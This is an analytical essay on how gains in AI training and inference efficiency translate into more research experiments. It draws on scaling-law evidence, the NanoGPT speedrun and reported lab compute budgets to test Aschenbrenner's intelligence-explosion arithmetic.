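A better reply is that the laboratory can choose not to move the frontier and keep training models of the same capability with less and less compute. K_train, measured in physical compute, then falls tenfold while K_res stays the same, so the number of near-frontier experiments rises from 100 to 1,000.

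The laboratory can run even more experiments by reassigning chips from training to research. Training a model at the frozen frontier now takes 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, which frees 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Added to the old experiment budget, that makes 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for 1,900 experiments at 10²³ FLOP each. That is 19 times as many as before, nearly double the increase Aschenbrenner promised. If the laboratory had started with three times as much compute for training as for research, as OpenAI did in 2024, the increase would be 37-fold.

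In exchange, the laboratory gives up the better model it could have trained with the same gain. A company that sells access to its models would have nothing more capable to offer while the freeze lasted, and a rival with similar methods could train a model with ten times the effective compute. If AI systems do the research, the laboratory may be able to run more copies of them during the freeze, but it won't have smarter ones.

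A laboratory that stopped increasing the size of its largest training runs would also lose information. Douglas gives this as one reason why laboratories keep training big models, and he warns that a team can keep making its methods more efficient at one scale while moving further from what works at a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that some innovations have a greater effect at higher training compute. A laboratory that never trained at those scales could easily undervalue them.

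Aschenbrenner suggests in *Situational Awareness* that a laboratory in the middle of an intelligence explosion might do only one or a few big training runs, saving up several orders of magnitude of efficiency gains for each. He calls this "kind of scary" because capabilities could then rise in sudden jumps.

Freezing the frontier postpones the problem of extrapolation and makes it larger. Suppose the laboratory in the example does this through three tenfold gains. Each experiment then takes 10²¹ FLOP, so the laboratory can run 100,000 a year without using any of the training budget. If it later applies all three gains to one run of 10²⁶ physical FLOP, that run has 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute. The experiments behind it had 10²⁴ each, a hundred-thousandth as much, whereas the laboratory used to rely on experiments with a hundredth of the large run's effective compute.

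A laboratory can also split a tenfold gain in training efficiency between a somewhat better model and more experiments. If it lets the effective compute of its frontier run grow only 3.2-fold, it can run 3.2 times as many near-frontier experiments.

### Experiments that mostly run a model

So far, each experiment has meant training a model from scratch. Many of the experiments Aschenbrenner has in mind involve reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. In the usual method for teaching reasoning, the model writes several solutions, called rollouts, to each problem in a batch, and a program or another model scores them. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring solutions more likely. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that the model must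 keep writing new rollouts, because each adjustment changes the model and the next rollouts should come from the updated version.

Writing the solutions often takes most of the time in a training step, even though it requires less compute than training on them. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses the standard estimate that generating one token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters. The formula C ≈ 6ND implies that training on one token takes about 6N. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each step. In their own tests, with shorter responses, it took 49% to 58%. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, generating and judging answers took about 385 seconds of a 413-second step.

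During reinforcement learning, a model generates text one token at a time, and the chips must repeatedly load from memory its parameters and stored data about the text so far. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies the speed of that memory as the main limit on generation. A FLOP budget is therefore a poor guide to how many reinforcement-learning experiments a laboratory can run, and chip-hours are a better one.

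The share of time spent on generation also rises with the length of the answers. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a project that taught two existing models to reason in Cantonese. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger. In the second stage, with longer reasoning, it took 81% and 87%. Reinforcement learning used 1,697 GPU-hours in total, or 2,472 including failed attempts, while the project's other training used 327.

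Many such experiments can start from the same pretrained model, so pretraining that model with less compute saves little on each experiment. A gain in training efficiency saves more if the new model also takes less compute to run, usually because it has fewer parameters.

Under the loss formula that Ho and colleagues start from, the number of experiments depends on the source of the gain. If the tenfold gain consists entirely of better data, the laboratory can reach the old capability with the least compute by keeping the number of parameters the same and training on a tenth as many tokens. Reinforcement learning on that model takes as much compute as before, so the laboratory can still run 100 experiments. If the gain consists entirely of better use of parameters, the model can be a tenth of the size, and the laboratory can run up to 1,000.

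Between these extremes, parameters and tokens might each fall by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten, which gives roughly 320 experiments. Aschenbrenner uses the same square-root rule in a footnote to *Situational Awareness*. He takes it from the Chinchilla scaling laws, under which parameters and data should grow in equal proportion as training compute increases.

Even the figure of 320 applies only if capability stays fixed. If the laboratory uses the gain to train a better frontier model with the same physical compute, the new model will have about as many parameters as its predecessor under the square-root rule. An experiment on the new model then takes about as much compute as one on the old model did.

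More efficient inference helps more directly, but a tenfold gain that speeds up only generation still yields fewer than ten times as many experiments. Suppose generation takes 85% of each step and becomes ten times faster. The step then takes 0.15 + 0.085 = 0.235 of its original time, so the laboratory can run 4.3 times as many experiments on the same chips. Even if generation took no time, the other 15% would limit the increase to 6.7-fold. Where generation takes only 49% of the time, making it ten times faster allows 1.8 times as many experiments.

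Some of the waste has little to do with how much compute each token takes. The larger Cantonese model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the clock time. Gholipour and colleagues note that in a common training method, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its solutions get the same score, even though generating them used compute. Choosing problems better can therefore save compute without making generation faster. Of the 80 methods they compare, only 12 report improvements in both the efficiency of producing rollouts and the amount of rollout work that learning requires. A published tenfold speed-up in generation may therefore bring much less than a tenfold saving on a whole experiment.

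Training and inference efficiency can also improve at similar rates for different reasons. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly the price of reaching a given test score has fallen. They limited the comparison to open models to control for competition between sellers, divided out the fall in hardware prices, and attributed the remaining gain of about threefold a year to algorithms. That is close to Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold for training. Byrnes, who quotes the estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, warns that the agreement is misleading and attributes most of the inference gain to distillation. If he is right, much of the inference gain makes experiments cheaper only at capability levels that a larger model has already reached.

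### Aschenbrenner's two illustrations

Aschenbrenner predicts that, in a year, automated researchers will be able to run 100,000 GPT-4-level experiments and tens of millions of GPT-3-level experiments on a laboratory's training cluster. This estimate depends on his forecast that effective compute will grow by about five orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4.

In the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects larger clusters to add two or three orders of magnitude of effective compute and efficiency gains to add about two, with a range of one to three. If hardware adds three and efficiency adds two, the larger cluster could train 100,000 GPT-4-level models for every one that the original cluster could train with the original methods. The hardware accounts for a factor of 1,000 and the new methods for a factor of 100. Aschenbrenner considers a hundredfold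 larger cluster very likely by the end of 2027, but a thousandfold larger one only plausible. With the hundredfold larger cluster and the same efficiency gain, the total would be 10,000.

He also writes that a laboratory will be able to train a GPT-4-level model in about a minute, if the original took three months. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so a 100,000-fold speed-up would cut the training time to 1.3 minutes. At that rate, the cluster could train about 400,000 such models a year, and 100,000 experiments would occupy it for about a quarter of the year.

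All of this assumes that experiments stay at a fixed capability level. After the scale-up, a GPT-4-level run would have only a hundred-thousandth of the frontier run's effective compute. If each experiment must instead use 1% of the frontier run's effective compute, a laboratory that uses as much compute for experiments as for that run can do 100 of them, the same number as when GPT-4 was the frontier model. Aschenbrenner accepts that GPT-4 scale will be small by then, but he thinks researchers can extrapolate from it, and points out that the original Transformer took only eight GPUs and a few days to train.

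The figure of 100,000 experiments also excludes any gains the automated researchers find themselves. If they achieved the five orders of magnitude he forecasts for the following year, the same chips could run ten billion GPT-4-level experiments a year. Long before that, a laboratory would probably prefer to run fewer, larger experiments, and h would no longer be 1.

Aschenbrenner also says that more efficient models will let the automated researchers run 100 times more experiments on, for example, new approaches to reinforcement learning. The cluster is no larger in this case, so the whole increase has to come from efficiency, specifically in inference. He bases the figure partly on the nearly thousandfold fall in the cost of scoring about 50% on a mathematics test, which combines two savings.

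The earlier saving, about 20-fold, came when GPT-4 replaced Minerva, an older model that had to write 64 solutions to each problem and take the most common answer. This saving would not fully carry over to reinforcement learning, which often needs several solutions to the same problem to compare. The later saving came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model whose price per token was 57 to 85 times lower than GPT-4's. Aschenbrenner counts this as 30-fold to allow for Flash possibly using more tokens. But prices reflect competition and cheaper chips as well as better algorithms.

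A smaller model that performs as well could in principle deliver most of the hundredfold increase, because it needs less compute for both generation and parameter updates. A hundredfold improvement in generation alone would allow only about six times as many experiments, because the other work makes up 15% of each step. At the threefold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, a hundredfold gain would take just over four years. Aschenbrenner's figure therefore also depends on automated researchers finding such gains much faster than people have.

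## Does a gain on the largest runs carry over to small experiments?

The arithmetic so far has assumed that a tenfold gain applies equally to runs of every size. But forecasters are mostly interested in gains on frontier runs, while laboratories do most of their testing on much smaller ones. If a method helps large runs more than small ones, a tenfold gain at the frontier reduces the compute needed for a small experiment by less than tenfold, so the laboratory can run fewer than ten times as many experiments.

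A scale-dependent gain is one whose size changes with the amount of training compute, because the new method changes the slope of the scaling curve as well as its position. A power law is the simplest way to write this:

A(C) = A_F × (C / C_F)^s

A_F is the gain on a frontier run of size C_F, and s measures how quickly the gain changes with scale. If s is 0, the gain is the same at every size. If s is 0.3, the gain halves with each tenfold reduction in run size. The number of experiments depends on A, the gain at the size of the experiment, not on A_F.

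### Transformers against LSTMs

The main evidence that slopes change comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, for which Gundlach and others at MIT trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of small sizes. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a network that reads text one token at a time and was standard before the Transformer. The team trained both on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million. Epoch AI puts the training compute at 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, with the LSTMs below 10¹⁷.

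In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Compute rose 30-fold between these two points and the gain rose 4.1-fold, so

s = log(26/6.3) / log(30) ≈ 0.42

At that rate, the gain grows about 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

A 2026 revision gives a fitted curve for each design:

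Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The gain is the LSTM's compute divided by C, so it is proportional to C^0.39, close to the figure from the two points. In the revision, the gain is 7.9-fold for runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP. A laboratory that switched from LSTMs to Transformers could therefore run about eight times as many experiments of that size, although the same switch was equivalent to hundreds of times more compute on its largest runs.

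### Two changes make up most of the total

The MIT team also tested smaller improvements by removing modern components one at a time from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Removing a newer activation function (a simple formula applied throughout the network) increased the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and removing rotary encoding of word order increased it by a factor of 1.44. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

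When the team reverted four components at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the results of reverting each one separately gives 3.55. The team compares reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old part works badly among new ones, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates how much each new part contributed. Transformers with and without these four improvements also had nearly parallel scaling curves, so the improvements reduced the compute needed by about the same small factor at every size tested.

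Besides the Transformer, the team found only one change whose gain depended strongly on scale, a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The rule that Kaplan and others published in 2020 puts most of any increase in compute into the model, whereas the Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases model size and training text about equally. The two rules nearly agree for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, and the paper's formula gives a gain of only 1.2-fold from switching to the Chinchilla rule. The gain rises to 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the formula would give about 46-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

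The team takes 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the size of a frontier training run in 2023. At that size, they estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6-fold from everything else they counted. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues' trend gives 22,000-fold for roughly the same years. The 6.5-fold difference could come from better data, from innovations the team didn't test, or from an error in the slopes.

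That last possibility is serious. The first version of the paper put the total at over 20,000-fold for runs of 10²³ FLOP, which is five orders of magnitude above the largest Transformer run and six above the largest LSTM run. Over six orders, an error of 0.1 in s changes the answer fourfold. In the revision, the team widened or narrowed the difference between the two fitted exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The LSTM's slope is also less certain than the Transformer's. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

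The direction of the result is more certain than its size, and it creates a problem for anyone who converts frontier gains into a number of experiments. Suppose a company discovers nothing new for several years and trains the same kind of model with more compute each year. The MIT team calculates that the company's measured efficiency would still grow by about 63% a year against an LSTM baseline, but would not grow at all against an ordinary Transformer. With the LSTM baseline, a forecaster would record a tenfold gain in under five years, even though the company's small experiments would still need as much compute as before.

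In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), James Tillman compares two total gains from the first version of the paper. The gain is 21,400-fold along the growing frontier, but only 155-fold for runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. These are 4.3 and 2.2 orders of magnitude, so on these figures each tenfold gain at the frontier came with only about a threefold gain in experiments of 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, which has already happened.

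### What a tenfold frontier gain saves on an experiment

If a new method brings a tenfold gain on frontier runs and the laboratory's experiments need only a fixed level of capability, the power law gives the increase in the number of experiments for three values of s.

| Size of experiment, as a share of the frontier run | Same gain at every scale (s = 0) | Mild dependence on scale (s = 0.1) | Transformer against LSTM (s = 0.39) |
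|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10-fold | 7.9-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 1% | 10-fold | 6.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 0.1% | 10-fold | 5.0-fold | 0.7-fold |

In the bottom right corner, the new method makes each experiment take more compute. The laboratory could keep the old method for runs of that size, but only if the results still apply to the new one. That isn't always the case. Researchers who want to improve how a mixture-of-experts model assigns tokens to experts, for example, have to train one.

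The right-hand column is probably an extreme case, because it uses the slope of the largest architectural change of the past decade. Some gains shrink as runs grow, which makes s negative, and the frontier figure then understates the compute saved on small experiments. The 12-fold gain from better data that Patel and Han measured in small runs may partly be of this kind, because *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Tillman cites, reports that with enough compute it is best not to filter training text at all.

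### Falling costs at one small target

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, directly records progress in small runs. Entrants all use eight H100 GPUs to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. The fastest run wins.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early records, which fell from 45 minutes to 7.8 minutes in nine steps. Entrants tuned the learning rate, introduced Muon, a new optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters during training), and stored some numbers at lower precision. By October 2026 the record stood at 39.9 seconds. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, then cut it to 6.7 seconds by giving the model retrieved hints based on n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens). In total, the time fell about 400-fold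 in under two and a half years. A machine that could once complete 32 of these runs in a day could now complete nearly 13,000, ignoring setup time.

This looks much faster than the estimates for the frontier, but many of the early records came from techniques already in use elsewhere. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), a post by a member of the MIT team written before Brunborg's record, therefore spreads the improvement over the seven years since GPT-2. On that basis, FLOP efficiency rises about 1.6-fold a year, or tenfold in roughly five years. Spreading the 155-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP over 2012 to 2023 gives almost the same rate, which the post calls suspiciously close. But for 2019 to 2023, the years both methods cover, the scaling experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun implies 6.8-fold.

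Part of that difference may come from tricks that work only at the contest's scale. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to scale, and the gains have been slightly larger for small models than for medium ones. N-gram hints may be one such trick, since a large model has room to learn common word sequences by itself. Muon did carry over to a large model when the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of it to train Kimi K2. According to the MIT team, scaling studies of Muon find little change in slope, so it should save about the same fraction of compute on a small experiment as on a large run.

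Many small experiments also have a fixed design. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that lets entrants change little more than the optimiser and training settings. They completed about 10,000 runs using 14,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.4 GPU-hours per run. Because the rules fix the network, a better architecture would not have let the agents complete more runs, even if it saved a lot of compute at the frontier.

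### Can small runs find the large gains?

Even if a gain does little to reduce the compute that small experiments need, those experiments might still be enough to discover the next gain, provided that methods that are valuable at scale also look promising in small runs.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues examined seven innovations in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They called an innovation compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears in large runs, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at every size. From published results, they estimated gains of 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer, 7- to 11-fold for mixture of experts and about 5- to 7-fold for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. They classed all three as compute-dependent. They judged rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady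 range, to be compute-independent, with gains of about 1.7-fold each.

They then tested several of the innovations in GPT-2-style models of two sizes. A figure below 1 in the table means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (a way to save memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
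| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A researcher who tried sparse attention only on the smaller model would have rejected it. But the two models differ in size by a factor of only about two, and neither compute-dependent method has a reported gain above 1 on the larger one. Some of the reported gains are also hard to reconcile with the losses listed beside them. With sparse attention, the larger model reached a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the baseline, which should give a gain above 1 by the study's definition. If the losses are right, the experiment supports scale dependence more strongly than the reported gains suggest.

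The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods also fell, by almost half, from the smaller size to the larger. If this reflects a real trend, such methods greatly reduce the compute that small experiments need but help a frontier run less.

Drawing on the study, Josephson (2025), a member of the XLab team, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. In the paper itself, Sanderson and colleagues are more cautious about discovery. They classify a method by where its main benefits appear, and accept that researchers may first notice it in smaller experiments.

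The Transformer's gain of more than 20-fold was already visible in a small run. Sanderson and colleagues base the low end of their 20-fold to 50-fold estimate on a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which matched or beat an older translation model trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That Transformer used about one three-millionth of 10²⁵ FLOP. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original Transformer paper, including the tests of individual components, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They ran on one machine with eight GPUs.

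About half of the 36 innovations Barnett catalogued would still have been possible if regulators had limited researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 GPUs. Nine required a negligible number of operations, usually because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Even these could require a lot of hardware. The developers of ZeRO, one of the nine, used a cluster hundreds of times as powerful as the Transformer team's machine to test their method for dividing a model's memory among many chips.

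Barnett's figures leave out unpublished failed experiments and most of the later work to check that a method holds up at scale. They are therefore lower bounds on the compute that researchers used, though perhaps not on what they needed, because they might have managed with less. If requirements keep rising at their past rate, the median for innovations that take more than negligible compute will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. Barnett notes that this would still be 10 to 100 times less than the compute used to train the largest models in 2025.

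This evidence suggests that small experiments can reveal some large gains but will make others look worthless. Josephson thinks leading laboratories address this with mid-scale experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which are small compared with a frontier run but larger than most outside researchers can run. Tillman adds that a scale-dependent method's advantage is easier to see in a larger run, because the method can then beat even a carefully tuned older one. A laboratory that relies on such methods has reason to use some of the compute it saves to make its experiments larger, so it can run fewer additional experiments.

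### Davidson's correction

Davidson replied to these concerns in November 2026. He accepts that scale-dependent methods weaken the case for a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone accelerates progress on a fixed stock of chips. Past gains partly reflect growth in training compute, which would nearly stop during such an explosion. But he argues that the resulting bias is probably small, and that its size depends on how companies measure their progress.

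In Davidson's invented example of a threefold yearly gain (3.3-fold before rounding), the company trained its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with three times as much. Davidson wants companies to measure the gain at the earlier scale too. They would train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP, then work out how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 2.5-fold.

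The two figures are close because the company compares this year's methods with last year's. Both include the Transformer, so its growing lead over the LSTM doesn't count as new progress. The only inflation comes from using the latest methods with three times as much compute. A comparison with a 2012 baseline includes the effect of more than a decade of scaling.

Even so, the correction lengthens the time needed for a tenfold gain from 23 months to 30, because a 2.5-fold yearly gain is about a quarter smaller than a 3.3-fold one on a logarithmic scale. This could matter if the returns to research are close to the threshold above which progress accelerates.

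Even Davidson's second comparison describes runs as large as last year's frontier model, and most experiments are much smaller. If his two gains lie on a power law, s is about 0.26. The gain would then be 1.4-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP and would disappear at about 3 × 10²³. Experiments at 1% of the 2025 frontier, or 10²³ FLOP, would need as much compute as before. Both gains are made-up numbers, so this calculation can't establish that the gain disappears, but it shows that a small correction at the frontier is compatible with a very large one for small experiments.

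Davidson's other invented example covers a wider range of compute, with mixture of experts giving a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10²⁵. Suppose a laboratory has 10²³ FLOP for experiments of 10²⁰ FLOP each. It can run 1,000 of them with the old method and 1,100 with the new one. A 4-fold gain, as at the frontier, would allow 4,000. The gain rises fairly slowly with scale, with s at about 0.11. Larger experiments would therefore gain more, about 2.4-fold at 10²³ FLOP.

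Published estimates of the gain from mixture of experts vary so widely that even this example is uncertain. The MIT team uses a gain of at most twofold. Tillman cites two studies that found much larger gains, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Both found that the gain grows with scale. If the second study is right, small experiments already benefit far more than in Davidson's example.

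### The measurements that would settle it

Companies could answer much of this question with data they probably already have. Measuring progress the way Davidson describes requires a scaling curve for last year's methods. A matching curve for this year's methods, extended down to the size of an ordinary experiment, would show the gain at every scale from there to the largest runs. Davidson asks companies to publish such comparisons. AI companies also hold the deciding data according to the description of Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with him and Tillman. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, and calls for better data from frontier models.

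The curves would need to cover test scores as well as loss. Tillman expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward that success, but he knows of no clean measurement of how the gain changes with compute. Outsiders would also need to know how a company divides its experiment compute between small and large runs. If most of it goes to runs at a tenth of frontier size, even a steep slope reduces the gain by only a limited amount, as the table of experiment sizes shows.

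A record of rejected ideas would help too. A company could retest a sample of methods that failed in small runs, this time at a larger scale, to see how often small experiments miss valuable gains.

The company could do a first check with four training runs, one with the old methods and one with the new at each of 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, plus its existing curve for the old methods. If the new methods were three times as efficient at both sizes, the company could run three times as many small experiments at fixed capability. If they were three times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.2 times as efficient at 10²³, it could run 20% more.

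## How much of a gain goes back into experiments, and how soon?

Even a gain that works equally well at every scale adds experiments only if the laboratory spends the freed compute on them. It could instead train a larger final model, serve more customers, or run more copies of the AI systems that now do part of its research. According to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a transcript page for an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, the company uses three kinds of chip interchangeably for model development, internal work and customers. The type of chip is therefore no great obstacle to moving compute between these uses. Podcast Digest's summary of the interview, *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, adds that Rao sets a minimum amount of compute for model development and would rather leave customers short than go below it.

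### How companies divide their compute

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figures cover one week in July, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). About 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development went to safety research, or 12% if only research done by AI counts. Anthropic considers these shares conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability. The other 94% could have gone to anything from a ten-minute test to the final run of a new model, so the figures don't show how much compute went into experiments.

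Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of that went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers.

The best breakdown of R&D spending is for OpenAI in 2024. The Information reported that the company spent about $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research compute, and "training" may include many trial runs. The $1 billion was also only part of the cost of research compute, because OpenAI was spreading that cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumes two years, which brings the full cost to $2 billion, and adds the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion of R&D compute.

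Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total. It based this on the models' likely size and the price of renting chips. On this estimate, OpenAI spent roughly nine times as much on all its other R&D.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they went public.

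| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for serving users | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | unknown |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third of $8.9 billion | unknown |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
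| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

Epoch AI inferred the 2025 figures for Anthropic from press reports written shortly before the year ended. For the Chinese companies, the last column covers slightly different months from the others. Denain and Wu warn that the error bars are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose training cost they had to guess, and without that model the share would be about 12%.

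The remaining 80 to 90% pays for experiments, but also for generating artificial training data and training models that the company never releases. These percentages are shares of spending rather than of arithmetic operations. Chips do fewer operations per hour in research than in a final run, because they sit idle when jobs fail, while researchers look for bugs and between experiments.

Better disclosure could separate these uses. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job with its owner, code, data and chip-hours, and publish audited totals, perhaps every two weeks. The published totals would still combine experiments, data generation and the training of new models as "capabilities R&D", but someone with access to the log could separate them.

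### Why cheaper training can cost more in total

People often use far more of something once it becomes cheaper, whereas the idea of freed compute assumes that a company goes on doing what it did before. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI, where the cost of compute is falling fast but use is growing faster, so total spending keeps climbing.

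The outcome depends on how strongly use responds to cost. Suppose use is proportional to p^(−ε), where p is the cost of training a model of a given quality. A tenfold efficiency gain then multiplies use by 10^ε and total spending by 10^(ε − 1). Spending falls by about two-thirds if ε is 0.5, leaving the company with spare chips, but doubles if ε is 1.3, so the company has to buy more.

So far, spending on compute has risen steeply. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year, and Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. Efficiency gains didn't necessarily cause this growth. Investors might have paid for large clusters even if training methods hadn't improved, and competition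 pushes companies to match their rivals' purchases.

The extra spending could go into experiments rather than larger final runs. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. At the chip speeds and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs very roughly $120 million to $560 million, or one to five days of Anthropic's current compute spending.

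Much of the growth comes from customers. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58% of its revenue in the third quarter. Serving users competes with research for chips, but it also pays for them. On Epoch AI's figures for 2025, Anthropic earned $4.5 billion from $2.7 billion of serving compute, or $1.67 per dollar. While customers want more than Anthropic can supply, moving a dollar of compute from research to customers could cover its own cost and leave 67 cents towards staff, other costs and new research chips. The research would have to wait for those chips.

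Some serving compute was never available for research. Microsoft runs licensed OpenAI models for its own products, and Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI's $1.8 billion figure excludes this use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of their compute.

Running AI researchers takes a smaller share, at least for now. In an Anthropic demonstration from April 2026, nine AI agents worked on a safety problem for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At this rate, running 10,000 agents around the clock would cost about $2 billion a year, or 5% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending. Harder projects could easily cost more per hour, particularly if the agents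 trained large models.

The *Compute Forecast* for the scenario AI 2027 predicts a similar share. In it, a leading company that has shifted towards automated research uses 5 to 10% of its compute to run the AI researchers, 20% to generate training data and 35% for large experiments. On that forecast, running the AI researchers would take fewer chips from experiments than final training runs and customers would.

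### All, half or none

A hypothetical laboratory uses 10²⁷ FLOP a year on R&D. A tenth goes to final training runs, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, and for simplicity the rest goes to experiments. If the laboratory finds a tenfold training-efficiency gain that works at every scale, it could repeat the whole year's work at the same level of capability with 10²⁶ FLOP, which would free 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

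If all the freed compute goes to experiments, they get 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and each one takes a tenth of what it did. The laboratory can run 11 times as many. With half of the freed compute it can run six times as many, and with none of it the same number as before. In general,

n₁/n₀ = 1 + f(g − 1)/e

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of experiments before and after, g is the gain, f is the fraction of freed compute that goes to experiments, and e is the share of R&D compute that experiments had at the start.

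| R&D compute before the gain | None moved to experiments | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% experiments, 10% final runs | 1-fold | 6-fold | 11-fold |
| 50% experiments, 50% final runs | 1-fold | 10-fold | 19-fold |
| 25% experiments, 75% final runs | 1-fold | 19-fold | 37-fold |

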